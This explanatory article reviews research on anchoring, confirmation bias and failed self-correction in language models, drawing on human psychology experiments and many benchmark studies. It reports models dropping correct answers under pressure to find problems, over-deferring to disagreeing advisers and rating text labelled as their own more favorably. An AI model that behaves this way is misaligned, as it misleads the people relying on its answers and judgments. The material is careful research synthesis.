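# Anchoring, confirmation bias and failed self-correction in language model reasoning

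## Background: generated text, self-correction and two human biases

Large language models are programs that produce text by predicting it piece by piece; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on them. Once a model has answered a question, its answer becomes part of the text it uses to predict what follows. Researchers have found that models often keep a wrong answer when someone asks them to check it, that they continue from errors inserted into their working, and that their checks tend to end with the same verdict they began with. Researchers describe these patterns with two terms from the psychology of human judgment, anchoring and confirmation bias, and use "failed self-correction" for a review that leaves an error uncorrected. Most of the measurements come from models released between 2023 and 2025, and some newer models do better, at least on some tasks.

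### How a model's words become its input

Given some text, a language model computes a probability for every token, a word or fragment of a word, in its vocabulary. A surrounding program picks one, usually a likely one, appends it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text. In an example from the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, the text starts as "Every effort moves you", and after the first token is added, the next prediction is based on those four words and the new one. If q is the question and w₁, w₂, w₃ and so on are the tokens of the reply, the model computes P(wᵢ | q, w₁, …, wᵢ₋₁), the probability of each token given the question and all the tokens before it. Course notes from Calvin University describe GPT, Claude and Gemma as working this way.

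The context is all the text a model reads when it produces the next token, including what it has written itself. Suppose a model multiplies 17 by 24 and writes 398 instead of 408. The wrong figure stays in the context because generation only adds text and cannot delete it. The model can write that the figure looks wrong and multiply again, or it can use 398 in later steps. Chat systems insert markers that show where the user's turn ends and the model's begins. A model can therefore distinguish its own words from the user's, and training can teach it to treat them differently, though experiments are needed to establish whether it does.

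Many models now write out their working, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. A reasoning model is one that its developers have trained to write a long trace first, usually by reinforcement learning, a method that rewards outputs that score well. Some models can run with or without a long trace. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) ran three sizes of the open-weight model Qwen3 on a guessing game with its "thinking mode" off and on. The models wrote seven or eight tokens per turn on average with the mode off and more than a thousand with it on. The trace is also part of the context, so an error early in it is an input to every later line and to the final answer.

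Researchers can also write part of the model's turn themselves, as a prefill that the model has to continue. *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, a documentation page from Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, gives an example. The user asks for the model's favorite color, and the developer's prefill ends with the words "it would be green because". The model then has to give reasons for a choice it did not make. Researchers can also use a prefill to put a mistake the model did not make, called an injected error, into what looks like the model's own working, and then observe how the model continues.

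Experimenters cannot use prefills with every model, which affects the available evidence. Anthropic did not offer them with Claude's extended thinking mode, and according to *Run Claude 4.6+ reliably across Anthropic, Bedrock, Vertex AI, and LiteLLM* (2026), a release note from the software company Agno, Claude 4.6 and later models do not support them at all. Experimenters can still prefill any text they like in open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, because they control the whole context.

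### Reviewing an answer with and without help

A model's first answer is its first complete answer to a question, before any review. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises that answer without information from outside the model. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) used two common procedures for this in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*. In the shorter one, the model answers, then sees the question and its answer again and writes a revised response. In the longer one, the model also writes a critique of its answer before revising it.

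External feedback is information about the answer from outside the model, such as a failed software test, a search result, or a person's remark that the total is wrong. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026), a study of small language models, defines it similarly and also includes external evaluation metrics. Separating external feedback from self-correction matters because a model that fixes its program after reading an error message has shown that it can use the message, but not that it could have found the bug alone.

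Experimenters can give a model outside information without meaning to. If they ask for a revision only when the first answer was wrong, the request itself reveals information from the answer key. Even a neutral "please check your answer" may carry a little information, since people tend to ask that when they have doubts. Reasoning models add another complication because they may already have produced, checked and replaced a result in the trace before giving a first answer. Stav and colleagues suggest this as one possible reason why a separate review added less for the strongest model they tested.

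### Anchoring and confirmation bias in people

Anchoring is the tendency for a value or answer seen earlier to pull a later judgment toward it. The standard demonstration comes from Tversky and Kahneman's *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). They spun a wheel of fortune in front of participants, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below the number that came up, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25 in the group whose wheel gave 10, and 45 in the group whose wheel gave 65. Paying participants for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

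Another of their experiments is closer to a language model's situation, because the participants produced the anchor themselves. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product on the blackboard. One group saw 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, and the other saw the same numbers in ascending order. Five seconds is too short to finish the calculation, so people may multiply the first few numbers and extrapolate. The first three numbers multiply to 336 in the descending order and 6 in the ascending order. The median estimates were 2,250 for the descending group and 512 for the ascending group, while the correct answer is 40,320. Unlike the number from the wheel, a partial product is informative about the answer, so it is a sensible starting point, but the students adjusted too little from it. Tversky and Kahneman considered such shortcuts usually effective but prone to predictable errors.

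Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, interpret or weigh evidence in ways that favor what one already believes. Much of the research on it goes back to a task in Wason's (1960) *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task*. Wason told 29 psychology students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a simple rule. They tried to discover the rule by writing down further sets of three numbers, with their reasons, and after each set he told them whether it fitted. He asked them to announce a rule only when they felt highly confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order.

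One 19-year-old student tried 8-10-12, 14-16-18, 20-22-24 and 1-3-5, got a yes each time, and announced that each number is the previous one plus two. Every set that fits that guess also fits the true rule, so testing such sets could not reveal her mistake. She then made three more wrong announcements, each a different wording of the idea that the steps are equal. She found the correct rule after trying 1-4-9, which got a yes even though its steps are unequal.

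Only six of the 29 students got the rule right in their first announcement. For each student, Wason calculated the ratio of sets that conflicted with the reasons given so far to sets that agreed with them. It averaged 1.79 among those six and 0.24 among the 22 whose first announcement was wrong. Some students who were told their rule was wrong reworded it and offered it again. Wason distinguished the capacity to reason from the readiness to do so, and thought the task called for "a disposition to refute, rather than vindicate assertions".

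Wason's reading has drawn objections. Nickerson (1998), in *Confirmation Bias*, a long review of the field, reports one from Wetherick: a student who tries 3-5-7 may be testing "numbers that go up by two" or trying to rule out "even numbers", and the set alone does not reveal which. Wason answered with further data in which many participants still gave no sign of understanding falsification. In later work, which Jhaveri and colleagues summarize, researchers pointed out that a test that fits one's guess can refute it if the true rule is narrower. Someone who suspects "any increasing numbers" when the rule is "up by two" will discover the mistake by trying 1-5-9. Choosing tests that fit the guess is a poor strategy in Wason's task because the hidden rule is so broad.

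Nickerson also distinguishes motivated bias, which defends a belief the person wants to keep, from unmotivated bias, which appears even when people have no stake in the answer. The psychologist Jonathan Evans went further. He accepted that people behave in a confirmatory way but denied that they intend to, since they may just find it hard to think of negative tests. The order of evidence also matters. In one experiment in the review, participants watched 60 draws of colored chips and judged which of two urns the chips came from. The first 30 draws favored one urn and the last 30 favored the other equally strongly, yet people leaned toward the urn favored by the early draws.

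In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016) tested whether people are less critical of an argument because it is their own. Their 237 online participants solved five logic problems and gave an argument for each answer. They then saw the problems again, each with an answer and argument from "another participant", and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers attributed a different answer to the participant and presented the participant's real answer and argument as somebody else's. Among those who did not notice the swap, 56% rejected their own argument. The rate was 66% for invalid answers and 41% for valid ones, so the added criticism fell mostly on arguments for invalid answers.

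In a repeat of the experiment, 174 people first gave a quick, intuitive answer. When the researchers then asked them to justify it and let them change it, participants changed 13% of their valid answers and 17% of their invalid ones, a difference that chance could easily explain. On the swapped problem, they rejected 58% of their own arguments, and again rejected bad arguments more often than good ones.

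About half of the participants in each experiment said they had noticed the swap, and the researchers left them out of the main analysis. *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, a report on the study in Discover magazine, noted that these participants tended to be the better reasoners, and that some of the rest may not have been paying much attention. The swap also changed two things at once, because participants who believed the argument was a stranger's also believed that they themselves had given a different answer, and so disagreed with its conclusion. Mercier and Sperber (2019) hold that an argument's source should not affect how people judge it once they have put in the same effort. They repeat the old point that a scoundrel's mathematical proof convinces a competent audience as well as an honest person's, and cite an experiment in which trust in the source did not seem to affect how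 people judged equally strong arguments. Disagreement with the conclusion may therefore explain much of the swap's effect.

Researchers use these terms to describe how language models behave. A model shows anchoring if its estimates move toward a number it saw earlier. It shows confirmation bias if, for example, the tests it chooses mostly fit its current guess. Jhaveri and colleagues used this measure when they gave eleven models a version of Wason's task. Neither term specifies what causes the behavior, which psychologists still debate in people.

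### Three questions about a reviewed answer

Studies of self-correction often mix three questions: whether the answer changes, whether the change is an improvement, and whether the same model would judge the same text differently if it had not written it.

Stav and colleagues found that a model can change many of its answers on review without becoming more accurate. On multiple-choice items from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a hard reasoning benchmark, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed 12.75% of all its answers from wrong to right and 13.25% from right to wrong. Accuracy barely moved, from 35% to 34.5%, even though at least 26% of the answers had changed. The true share may be higher, since these figures don't count wrong answers replaced by other wrong answers. On logic puzzles whose solutions are easy to check, the same model changed 17.9% from wrong to right and none from right to wrong. Across the whole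 study, review helped more often than it hurt.

Let a be the share of first answers that are right, r the share of wrong answers that review corrects, and d the share of right answers that review makes wrong. Accuracy then changes by (1 − a)r − ad. For the multiple-choice items, r was about 20% and d about 38%. The formula also shows why good models have less to gain from review. At 90% accuracy, review improves accuracy only if r is more than nine times d.

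A model may accept its own faulty proof because it wrote the proof or because it lacks the knowledge to detect the fault. One way to test whether authorship matters is to show the unchanged proof to the same model in a fresh context, a new run that does not contain its earlier answer or reasoning. If the model accepts the proof there too, authorship explains little of the failure.

Labelling material as a model's own can raise the model's rating of it, regardless of who produced it. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), models scored identical material marked either as their own or as another's. The "self" label raised scores by 0.29 to 0.57 points on all four qualities rated. Actual authorship made almost no difference. The averages for the two sources were 4.92 and 4.91 under the "self" label, and 4.50 and 4.48 under the "other" label.

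Keeping an answer is not a fault in itself, because a well-founded answer should survive review. Nickerson makes a similar case for human beliefs. Most beliefs that matter have evidence on both sides, people can hold them for good reasons that they cannot recite on demand, and someone who dropped a belief at the first contrary fact would change views far too often. In intrinsic self-correction, there may be no contrary fact, only a request to look again. Keeping an answer is a fault when it comes from commitment, which means holding a conclusion more firmly than the evidence warrants because one has already reached it. Trouche's participants seem to show commitment, since they kept their valid and invalid answers at nearly the same rate when they had to justify them. But equal rates do not prove it, because a model that could not tell right answers from wrong ones would also keep both equally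 often, regardless of who had written them.

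## Asking a model to review its own answer

In 2023 several research groups proposed that a language model could improve its own answers by criticizing them. In Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, the model writes a draft, comments on it, revises it using the comments, and can repeat the cycle. Shinn and colleagues designed Reflexion for tasks that a model attempts more than once. After a failed attempt, the model writes a note on what went wrong and reads it before trying again. Kim and colleagues used a similar loop and reported gains of about 7% on school math problems and about 15% on commonsense questions.

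Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, examined where such gains came from. As in the earlier work, each model answered a question, critiqued its answer and then revised it, with at most two rounds of review. The questions were 1,319 grade-school math word problems from GSM8K, 1,221 multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge from CommonSenseQA, and 100 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining several facts and which the models had to answer from memory. GPT-3.5 answered all of these questions, while GPT-4 answered 200 random questions each from GSM8K and CommonSenseQA.

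Kim's and Shinn's groups had compared each answer with the answer key and stopped the loop as soon as the model was right. Huang and colleagues ran the loop this way, then ran it without the key, so that the model had to decide whether to keep its answer. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Model and benchmark | First answer | Review, stopped by the key | Unaided, one round | Unaided, two rounds |
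|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 75.1 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 38.1 | 41.8 |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 26.0 | 29.0 | 25.0 | 25.0 |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 95.5 | 97.5 | 91.5 | 89.0 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 79.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 49.0 | 43.0 |

Accuracy rose in all six cases when the answer key determined which answers the model revised, but was lower in all six after two rounds without the key. With the key, the model revises only wrong answers, so its score cannot fall. On a multiple-choice question, each request to revise also rules out an option. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so guessing among the other four after a wrong first answer gives an even chance of finding the right one within two tries. Such guessing would have raised GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to about 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached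 with the key.

Some of the unaided losses are small. On GSM8K, GPT-4's drop was 13 questions out of 200, and GPT-3.5's was only 1.2 points. The wording of the request also mattered. The prompt for GPT-3.5 was "Review your previous answer and find problems with your answer", which implies that there are problems, and a model may change its answer in response, as it may when a user objects. Huang and colleagues tried three wordings on two further models. Under the mildest, "Verify whether your answer is correct, and provide an explanation", GPT-4-Turbo went from 91.5% to 91.0% on GSM8K, a difference of one question, but the open-weight model Llama 2 70B still fell from 62.0% to 41.5%. None of the wordings improved either model's score.

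GPT-3.5 kept its first answer on 74.7% of the GSM8K problems. When it did change an answer, it was more likely to make a right answer wrong than a wrong answer right. On CommonSenseQA, by contrast, accuracy fell by 37.7 points in a single round of review, so the model must have abandoned about half of its right answers or more. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options in that test tend to look somewhat relevant, so a request to find problems pushes the model toward one of them. They think the underlying fault is that the models could not judge whether their reasoning was correct. A model that cannot judge this can both keep wrong answers and drop right ones.

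Two of GPT-3.5's reviews illustrate this. In one problem, a host invites 16 friends and needs 0.75 gift bags per guest, because a quarter of them will not come, and each bag costs $2. The model first subtracted the absent quarter twice and answered $18. Its review missed the double subtraction and attributed the error to the figure of 0.75 bags per guest, which the problem gives, but still reached the correct answer, $24. In the other problem, a man eats two yogurts a day for 30 days, and four yogurts cost $5. The model correctly answered $75, but its review began by stating that the calculation contained a mistake, in nearly the same words as the successful review.

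Huang and colleagues also traced one of Self-Refine's gains to a weak first prompt. The task was to write a text using all of 20 to 30 given words, but only the feedback step made clear that every word was required. In Madaan's results, review raised the share of words used from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues stated the requirement at the start, GPT-3.5's first drafts used 81.8% of the words, and Self-Refine's review lowered that to 75.1%. They also urged researchers to compare review with other methods that use the same number of model calls, since a plain majority vote had outperformed debate between copies of a model in such a comparison.

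### Repairs against damage

Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. It then reviews its answers, correcting 30% of the wrong ones and spoiling 4% of the right ones. That is 30 answers corrected and 36 spoiled, so accuracy falls from 90% to 89.4%. The model was seven and a half times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one, but accuracy still fell because there were nine times as many right answers to spoil.

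Review raises accuracy only if (1 − a)r is greater than ad, where a is again the first accuracy, r the repair rate and d the damage rate. The break-even accuracy is therefore r/(r + d). With a repair rate of 30% and a damage rate of 4%, review helps a model whose first accuracy is below about 88% and harms one above it. A model that starts at 80% would gain 2.8 percentage points.

This explains much of the contrast in the table. When the answer key determines when to stop, d is zero, so every repair raises the score. In the unaided runs, GPT-4 started with only nine wrong GSM8K answers out of 200, so repairs could have added at most 4.5 percentage points. It finished with 13 fewer right answers, so it must have changed at least 13 of its 191 right answers to wrong ones, or nearly 7%.

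A model could do better by revising only the answers it doubts. *The Calibration Floor* (Chen, Qu and Wang, 2026) gives the resulting change in accuracy as (1 − a)sr − afd, where s is the share of wrong answers the model selects for revision and f is the share of right answers it selects. In the example above, a model that selected 80% of its wrong answers and 20% of its right ones would gain 1.7 points instead of losing 0.6, assuming the same repair and damage rates among the selected answers. The benefit depends on how well the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, an ability that Huang and colleagues found lacking.

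### Finding a mistake and correcting it

In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) measured error finding and error correction separately. They collected 2,186 step-by-step solutions that PaLM 2, a Google model, had written for five kinds of puzzle, including sorting words alphabetically and tracking objects that people swap. For four kinds of puzzle, at least three people looked for the first wrong step in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of this work for the fifth. Some mistakes were plain. In one sorting problem, PaLM 2 correctly placed "hypochlorite" before "phone" and "ponderosa", then left it out of the combined list two steps later.

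Five models then had to name the first wrong step or say that there was none. GPT-4 did best, at 52.9%, when it gave a yes or no for each step. GPT-3.5 never got above 14.8%. When GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning about each step, it was right on 90.7% of the object-tracking puzzles but only 10.3% of the logical deduction puzzles. The models also raised more false alarms on reasoning that contained no mistakes when they judged each step separately, and more still when they reasoned about each one. A more thorough search for mistakes can therefore raise the damage rate along with the repair rate.

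GPT-4 was reviewing another model's reasoning here, so bias toward its own answer cannot explain why it was wrong in nearly half of the cases. PaLM 2 was reviewing its own reasoning and scored 24.7% at best, between GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. The models differ too much in ability for this comparison to rule out an effect of authorship, but the results show that 2023 models had serious trouble finding mistakes even when they had not made them.

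To test correction, Tyen and colleagues gave PaLM 2 the location of the mistake. They cut off its working just before the wrong step, had it retry that step up to eight times until it produced a different one, and let it continue from there. Depending on the puzzle, this corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong final answers. Restarting from a random step corrected only 5% to 22%, so knowing the location helped. The method also turned up to 11% of right answers into wrong ones, in cases where the working contained a mistake or a step had been wrongly marked as one.

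On object tracking, the correction method fixed 43.9% of wrong answers and spoiled 6.7% of right ones. Tyen and colleagues point out that such rates would raise a model's accuracy from 50% to 68.6%, but would lower it from 99% to 92.8% in a stronger model. They also simulated mistake-finders of varying accuracy. For most of the puzzles, the method corrected more answers than it spoiled once the mistake-finder was right about 60% to 70% of the time. GPT-4's overall accuracy at finding mistakes was below that range.

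"Correct" has a loose meaning in this experiment. The procedure deletes the wrong step and everything after it, so the model only has to try a different step and never has to repair a mistake that is still in its context. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) reports the opposite result on a harder version of GSM8K, where hints about the location of the error made all three tested models do worse. Removing an error may help more than pointing out where it is, though the two studies also used different models and tasks.

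Li also found that a weaker model corrected a larger share of its errors. GPT-3.5, which initially answered 66% of questions correctly, corrected 26.8% of its errors, while a DeepSeek model with an initial accuracy of 94% corrected 16.7%. Li hypothesizes that strong models make fewer but deeper errors, which are harder to correct through review. This is plausible, but the DeepSeek model made only 30 errors on 500 questions, so its correction rate is based on about five corrections.

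Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) surveyed research on self-correction in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* They found no study that showed successful self-correction using feedback from a prompted model, except on tasks unusually well suited to it. Self-correction did work when reliable external feedback was available, or after large-scale training for the purpose.

### Higher scores and unreadable answers

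Later results look better. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (Tie, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) tested eight review methods on its CorrectBench benchmark, with models including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3. Averaged over the models, Self-Refine added 5.3 points on GSM8K, 6.7 on the harder MATH problems and 22.1 on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Reflexion added 3.4 points on GSM8K when it had external tools but lost 18.8 without them.

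Tie and colleagues also directly measured how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed wrong answers and spoiled right ones on three hard question sets. With Chain-of-Verification, a method in which the model writes questions to test its draft and then answers them, it fixed 40.8% of the wrong answers and spoiled 7.5% of the right ones. At those rates, review would help any model whose first answers are less than about 84% accurate. DeepSeek-V3, which Tie and colleagues class as a reasoning model, scored about the same after review on most sets. They suggest that it already does much of its correcting before its first answer.

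These gains should be discounted somewhat. On GSM8K, asking the models to think step by step from the start added 5.5 points, slightly more than Self-Refine did. This recalls Huang's complaint about weak first prompts. Tie and colleagues also used only about 100 questions per set. The largest gain, on GPQA, is the oddest, because the average first score was 18.6%. GPQA questions normally have four options, so guessing would get 25%. If the models saw the options, something besides weak reasoning must have lowered their first scores.

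Chen and colleagues studied one possible cause of score changes after review, which is whether the grading program can read the reply. Benchmarks often use a program that searches for the final answer in an agreed format and marks the reply wrong if it finds none. A reply may be unreadable because the model reached its length limit before answering, or because it copied a placeholder such as "<answer>" without filling it in. If only the reply after review is readable, the score can rise even though the model has not revised its answer. Chen and colleagues divided each change in accuracy into three parts: changes of answer where both replies were readable, right answers that became readable, and right answers that became unreadable.

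The analysis covered 29 combinations of task, prompt and model, using Qwen3.5 models with 0.8 to 9 billion parameters and Gemma 4 with 12 billion, all without long reasoning traces. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, review raised the 9-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 14.5 points. Of that gain, 13.8 points came from answers that had become readable and 0.7 from answers that changed.

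A reply that becomes readable after review may also contain a different answer, so Chen and colleagues ran a further test. They kept the working the model had written before and after review, and forced it to add only an option letter. The gain fell from 14.5 points to 5.3. Across the eight combinations with many unreadable replies, this step closed a median of 71% of the gap between the raw gain and the gain from changed answers alone. The remaining 5.3 points could be a real effect of review, or forcing the letter could itself have prompted a slightly different answer.

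Formatting can also make review look harmful. Under an earlier set of prompts, replies after review often hit the length limit, and the 2-billion-parameter model's GSM8K score fell by 21.3 points. With clearer prompts and a higher limit, it fell by 1.7. Some of the losses in older studies could have the same cause, since researchers seldom separated the effects of formatting from those of review itself.

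After this correction, the models mostly kept their answers. They had been told to fix errors if needed and otherwise leave the answer unchanged. Models with 4 billion parameters or more changed at most about 3% of their readable answers, except on programming tasks and TriviaQA, a set of short factual questions. The 4-billion-parameter model changed none of its readable CommonSenseQA answers, whereas GPT-3.5 had abandoned at least half of its correct ones when Huang and colleagues told it to find problems. The smallest models changed up to 20% of their readable answers, usually for the worse. Revising only the doubtful answers offered little help to either group, because the small models' confidence was too unreliable and the larger models rarely produced a better answer.

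Two much larger models, Hy3 from Tencent and Nemotron 3 Ultra from Nvidia, gained between 8 and 27.5 points from review, but changes from one readable answer to another had no net effect on their scores. This evidence is weaker because between 22% and 49% of their first replies were unreadable, and the comparison of readable pairs leaves those out. Replies that reached the length limit may well belong to the hardest problems, where a second look might change the most.

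### Tasks on which unaided review helps

The form of an answer affects how often models change it on review. Rahmani, Krishna and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Correcting Large Language Models*, tested six models, ranging from one with 1.7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.0 Flash, on two sets of questions, one about ambiguous pronouns and the other about common misconceptions. The models answered each question both as multiple choice and in free form, and could review their answers up to five times. Free-form answers changed often. Early changes tended to correct errors, while later ones increasingly replaced right answers with wrong ones. Multiple-choice answers seldom changed, whether they were right or wrong. Most of the accuracy curves were flat after the first round or two.

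This again differs from GPT-3.5's behavior on CommonSenseQA, and the request may be part of the reason. Rahmani and colleagues asked the models only to review their previous responses and give a final answer. How often a model changes its answers seems to depend a good deal on what the request implies, and changing them more often doesn't help unless the model can judge when to change them.

The clearest gains come from tasks where an answer is hard to find but easy to check. Stav and colleagues used Boolean satisfiability, in which the model must set variables to true or false so that every clause of a formula holds. Checking a proposed solution only requires going through the clauses. Review raised the accuracy of Mistral Large from 34.6% to 65.0%, DeepSeek V3.1 from 78.6% to 92.7% and Gemini 3 Pro from 97% to 100%. On average, it removed about two thirds of the errors.

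The prompts somewhat favored review. Only the second prompt told the model to check each clause in turn. On the open-ended items from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where all five models also gained, the first prompt described the model as a "precise short-answer engine", and only the later steps asked for reasoning. Part of those gains may come from the extra reasoning, which the model could have done the first time.

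Extra reasoning alone does not explain the satisfiability results, though. A model that just tried again, especially a weak one, would lose many of its right answers. Mistral Large corrected about half of its wrong answers and made only about 6% of its right ones wrong, which suggests that it could tell correct solutions from faulty ones.

The 23 kinds of task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard show a similar pattern. Averaged over the five models, review added 16.2 points on logic-grid puzzles, 13.4 on puzzles about who is lying and 12.7 on arithmetic with times and dates. It also added 7.9 points on word sorting, one of the puzzles in which the models of 2023 had trouble finding mistakes. It lowered scores by 4.3 points on movie recommendations, 3.4 on recognizing sarcasm and 2.5 on sports questions. Stav and colleagues had two language models rate each task, and the gains tended to be larger on tasks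 rated easier to check (a rank correlation of 0.65) and on tasks that needed more reasoning (0.54).

Short factual answers are a minor exception. On TriviaQA, Chen and colleagues found that changed answers added 3 points for the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.7 for the 9-billion-parameter one, even though a model has no obvious way to check such answers without outside information.

When a task has no clear standard for a good enough answer, a model asked to review its answer can change it unnecessarily. In the word game Codenames, one player gives a one-word clue to guide a partner to certain words and away from others. When asked to review its clue, Claude Haiku 4.5 replaced it 98.7% of the time, and its average score fell from 0.99 to 0.89. The other four models replaced their clues less often, and their scores rose.

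## Showing or hiding a model's first answer

A model that reviews its first answer may repeat it because seeing the answer influenced the model, or because the same knowledge led it to the same conclusion again. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) separated these possibilities in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism* by removing the first answer from the context in half of their conditions.

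Most of their questions asked for the latitude of a city and offered two options, such as 16.8 and 25.3 for Ban Pa Sak. The model answered "a" or "b". In a second turn, it saw advice from another language model, with a stated accuracy of between 50% and 100% on such questions, and read that it could change its answer. The researchers invented this adviser, so they could choose its answer and accuracy. The advice agreed with the first answer, disagreed with it, or was replaced by "xx". The researchers either left the model's first answer visible or replaced it with "xx" too. Gemma 3 12B, an open-weight model from Google, answered 2,000 questions in each of the 36 combinations of these conditions.

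### Reading confidence from the output probabilities

Kumaran and colleagues did not ask the model how confident it was. The reply had to begin with "My answer is:", so the next token had to be one of the two letters. Before a program picks that token, the model gives each letter a raw score, called a logit. If the scores are x_a and x_b, the confidence in b is

exp(x_b/τ) / (exp(x_a/τ) + exp(x_b/τ)).

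Setting the constant τ, called the temperature, above 1 makes the confidence less extreme. The researchers set it to 3.3 for Gemma 3 12B after testing the model on 40,000 other questions, so that answers with 75% confidence would be right about 75% of the time. For example, if b scores 3.3 higher than a, the confidence in b is 73%, whereas it would be 96% with τ at 1.

The researchers could measure how confident the model was in its answer, delete the answer, and ask again, because the model's only record of its answer in this experiment was the text in its context. Psychologists cannot do this with people, who remember making and rating a choice.

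### What a visible answer changes

Gemma 3 12B changed its first answer in 13.1% of trials when that answer was shown to it and in 32.5% when it was hidden. Without advice, it never changed a visible answer but changed about 12% of hidden ones, a figure inferred from the averages. The table compares four models. Its last column shows how much confidence each model lost after disagreement when its answer was hidden, divided by the loss that would be correct under probability theory.

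| Model | Fewer changes when answer visible, all advice (points) | Changed after disagreement, answer hidden | Changed after disagreement, answer visible | Loss of confidence relative to ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 19.4 | 85.0% | 39.2% | 2.58 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 16.7 | 73.8% | 39.2% | 3.40 |
| GPT-4o | 15.3 | 87.9% | 83.8% | 2.44 |
| o1-preview | 24.5 | 81.8% | 36.2% | not measurable |

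GPT-4o stuck to its visible answers only when it received no opposing advice. Without any advice, it changed 0.7% of visible answers, compared with 35.2% of hidden ones. The gap between visible and hidden answers was largest for o1-preview, an early reasoning model, so writing a reasoning trace did not remove the effect. However, o1-preview answered only 150 questions per condition. A fifth model, DeepSeek 7B, changed its answer more often when the adviser agreed (47.2%) than when it disagreed (33.7%). This model evidently could not use the advice, and the researchers did not analyze it further.

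A model might keep a visible answer by copying it without using the question again. To test this, Kumaran and colleagues asked a model which of two two-digit numbers was even, and in some trials showed it the wrong answer as its own. The model changed 74.5% of these wrong answers but only 8.8% of its real answers, which were right, so it was using the question. However, the task was so easy that the model always got it right the first time, and copying could still contribute when a model is less confident.

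Another possibility is that text in the context outweighs knowledge stored in the model's weights. To test this, the researchers listed 400 invented cities and their latitudes in the prompt, so that everything the model needed was in the context. The model still changed fewer answers when they were visible (17.2%) than when they were hidden (33.2%).

The gap disappeared when Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma that the first answer came from another model of similar size. Gemma then changed 33.2% of visible answers and 31.3% of hidden ones. It relied on its own earlier answer and ignored the other model's, even though an independent answer deserves some weight and its own added nothing to what it already knew. Kumaran and colleagues call this a choice-supportive bias, after the human tendency to judge an option more favorably because one has chosen it, and attribute it to a drive for self-consistency.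 The new prompt also said that the other model's accuracy was unknown, which may have contributed to the difference.

### How far disagreement should move a model

Suppose a model is 75% confident in b, and an adviser who is right 70% of the time says a. If b is correct, the adviser says a with probability 0.3. If a is correct, the adviser says a with probability 0.7. By Bayes' rule, the probability that b is correct is now

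(0.3 × 0.75) / (0.3 × 0.75 + 0.7 × 0.25) = 0.225 / 0.400 ≈ 0.56.

The model should lose about 19 points of confidence but keep its answer. If the adviser had said b, confidence should have risen to 87.5%, a gain of 12.5 points. Even an ideal observer can therefore change its confidence more after disagreement than after agreement, which is why Kumaran and colleagues compared each change with the ideal one. When Gemma 3 12B could not see its first answer, its confidence rose 1.1 times as much as the ideal after agreement and fell 2.58 times as much after disagreement. In the example, that would lower the model's confidence in b from 75% to about 27%, and it would switch to a.

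With two options, an ideal observer switches only if the adviser's accuracy exceeds its own confidence. With a 70% accurate adviser, Gemma switched more than half the time unless its own confidence was above about 96%. An adviser with 50% accuracy is no better than a coin toss and should change nothing, but Gemma still usually switched when its own confidence was below 77%.

The same model can therefore give its own answer too much weight and also overreact to disagreement. Seeing its own answer raised Gemma 3 12B's confidence in that answer by 21 points on average, without any new information. When an adviser disagreed with a visible answer, confidence fell about twice as far as it should have, after the researchers allowed for this boost. In the example, these averages would raise confidence in b by 21 points and then lower it by about 38, to 58%. That is close to the ideal 56% only because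 the two errors nearly cancel.

The measured results show the same cancellation in some models. After disagreement with a visible answer, Gemma 3 12B was overconfident by 9 points on average, and the 27B model by less than 1 point. GPT-4o was underconfident by 25 points because its reaction to disagreement outweighed the boost.

Kumaran and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences may make models too ready to defer. That could explain the overreaction to disagreement, but not the extra confidence in a visible answer. They found no confirmation bias in the narrow sense of giving too much weight to supporting evidence. They could test this properly only with hidden answers, because confidence in visible answers was already above 90% in most trials where the adviser agreed.

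Newer models do not necessarily become more confident as they build on their own answers. *Self-Anchoring Calibration Drift in Large Language Models* (2026) recorded the confidence that three models stated as they did this over five turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6's confidence fell slightly, mainly on open-ended questions, where it went from about 87% to 78%. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro showed no significant change. The paper's hypothesis was that confidence would rise, but there was little room for a rise on factual and technical questions, where all three models were already 98% to 100% confident. Stated confidence may also differ from the confidence implied by a model's output probabilities.

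### Does hiding the answer only add randomness?

When its first answer is hidden, a model has to choose again, and that choice is partly random. These experiments sampled each letter from the model's unadjusted probabilities. If the model gives b a 96% chance each time, two independent picks will differ about 8% of the time, even though its judgment hasn't changed. When the first answer is visible, the model can repeat it. Some of the gap between 13.1% and 32.5% may therefore be due to chance.

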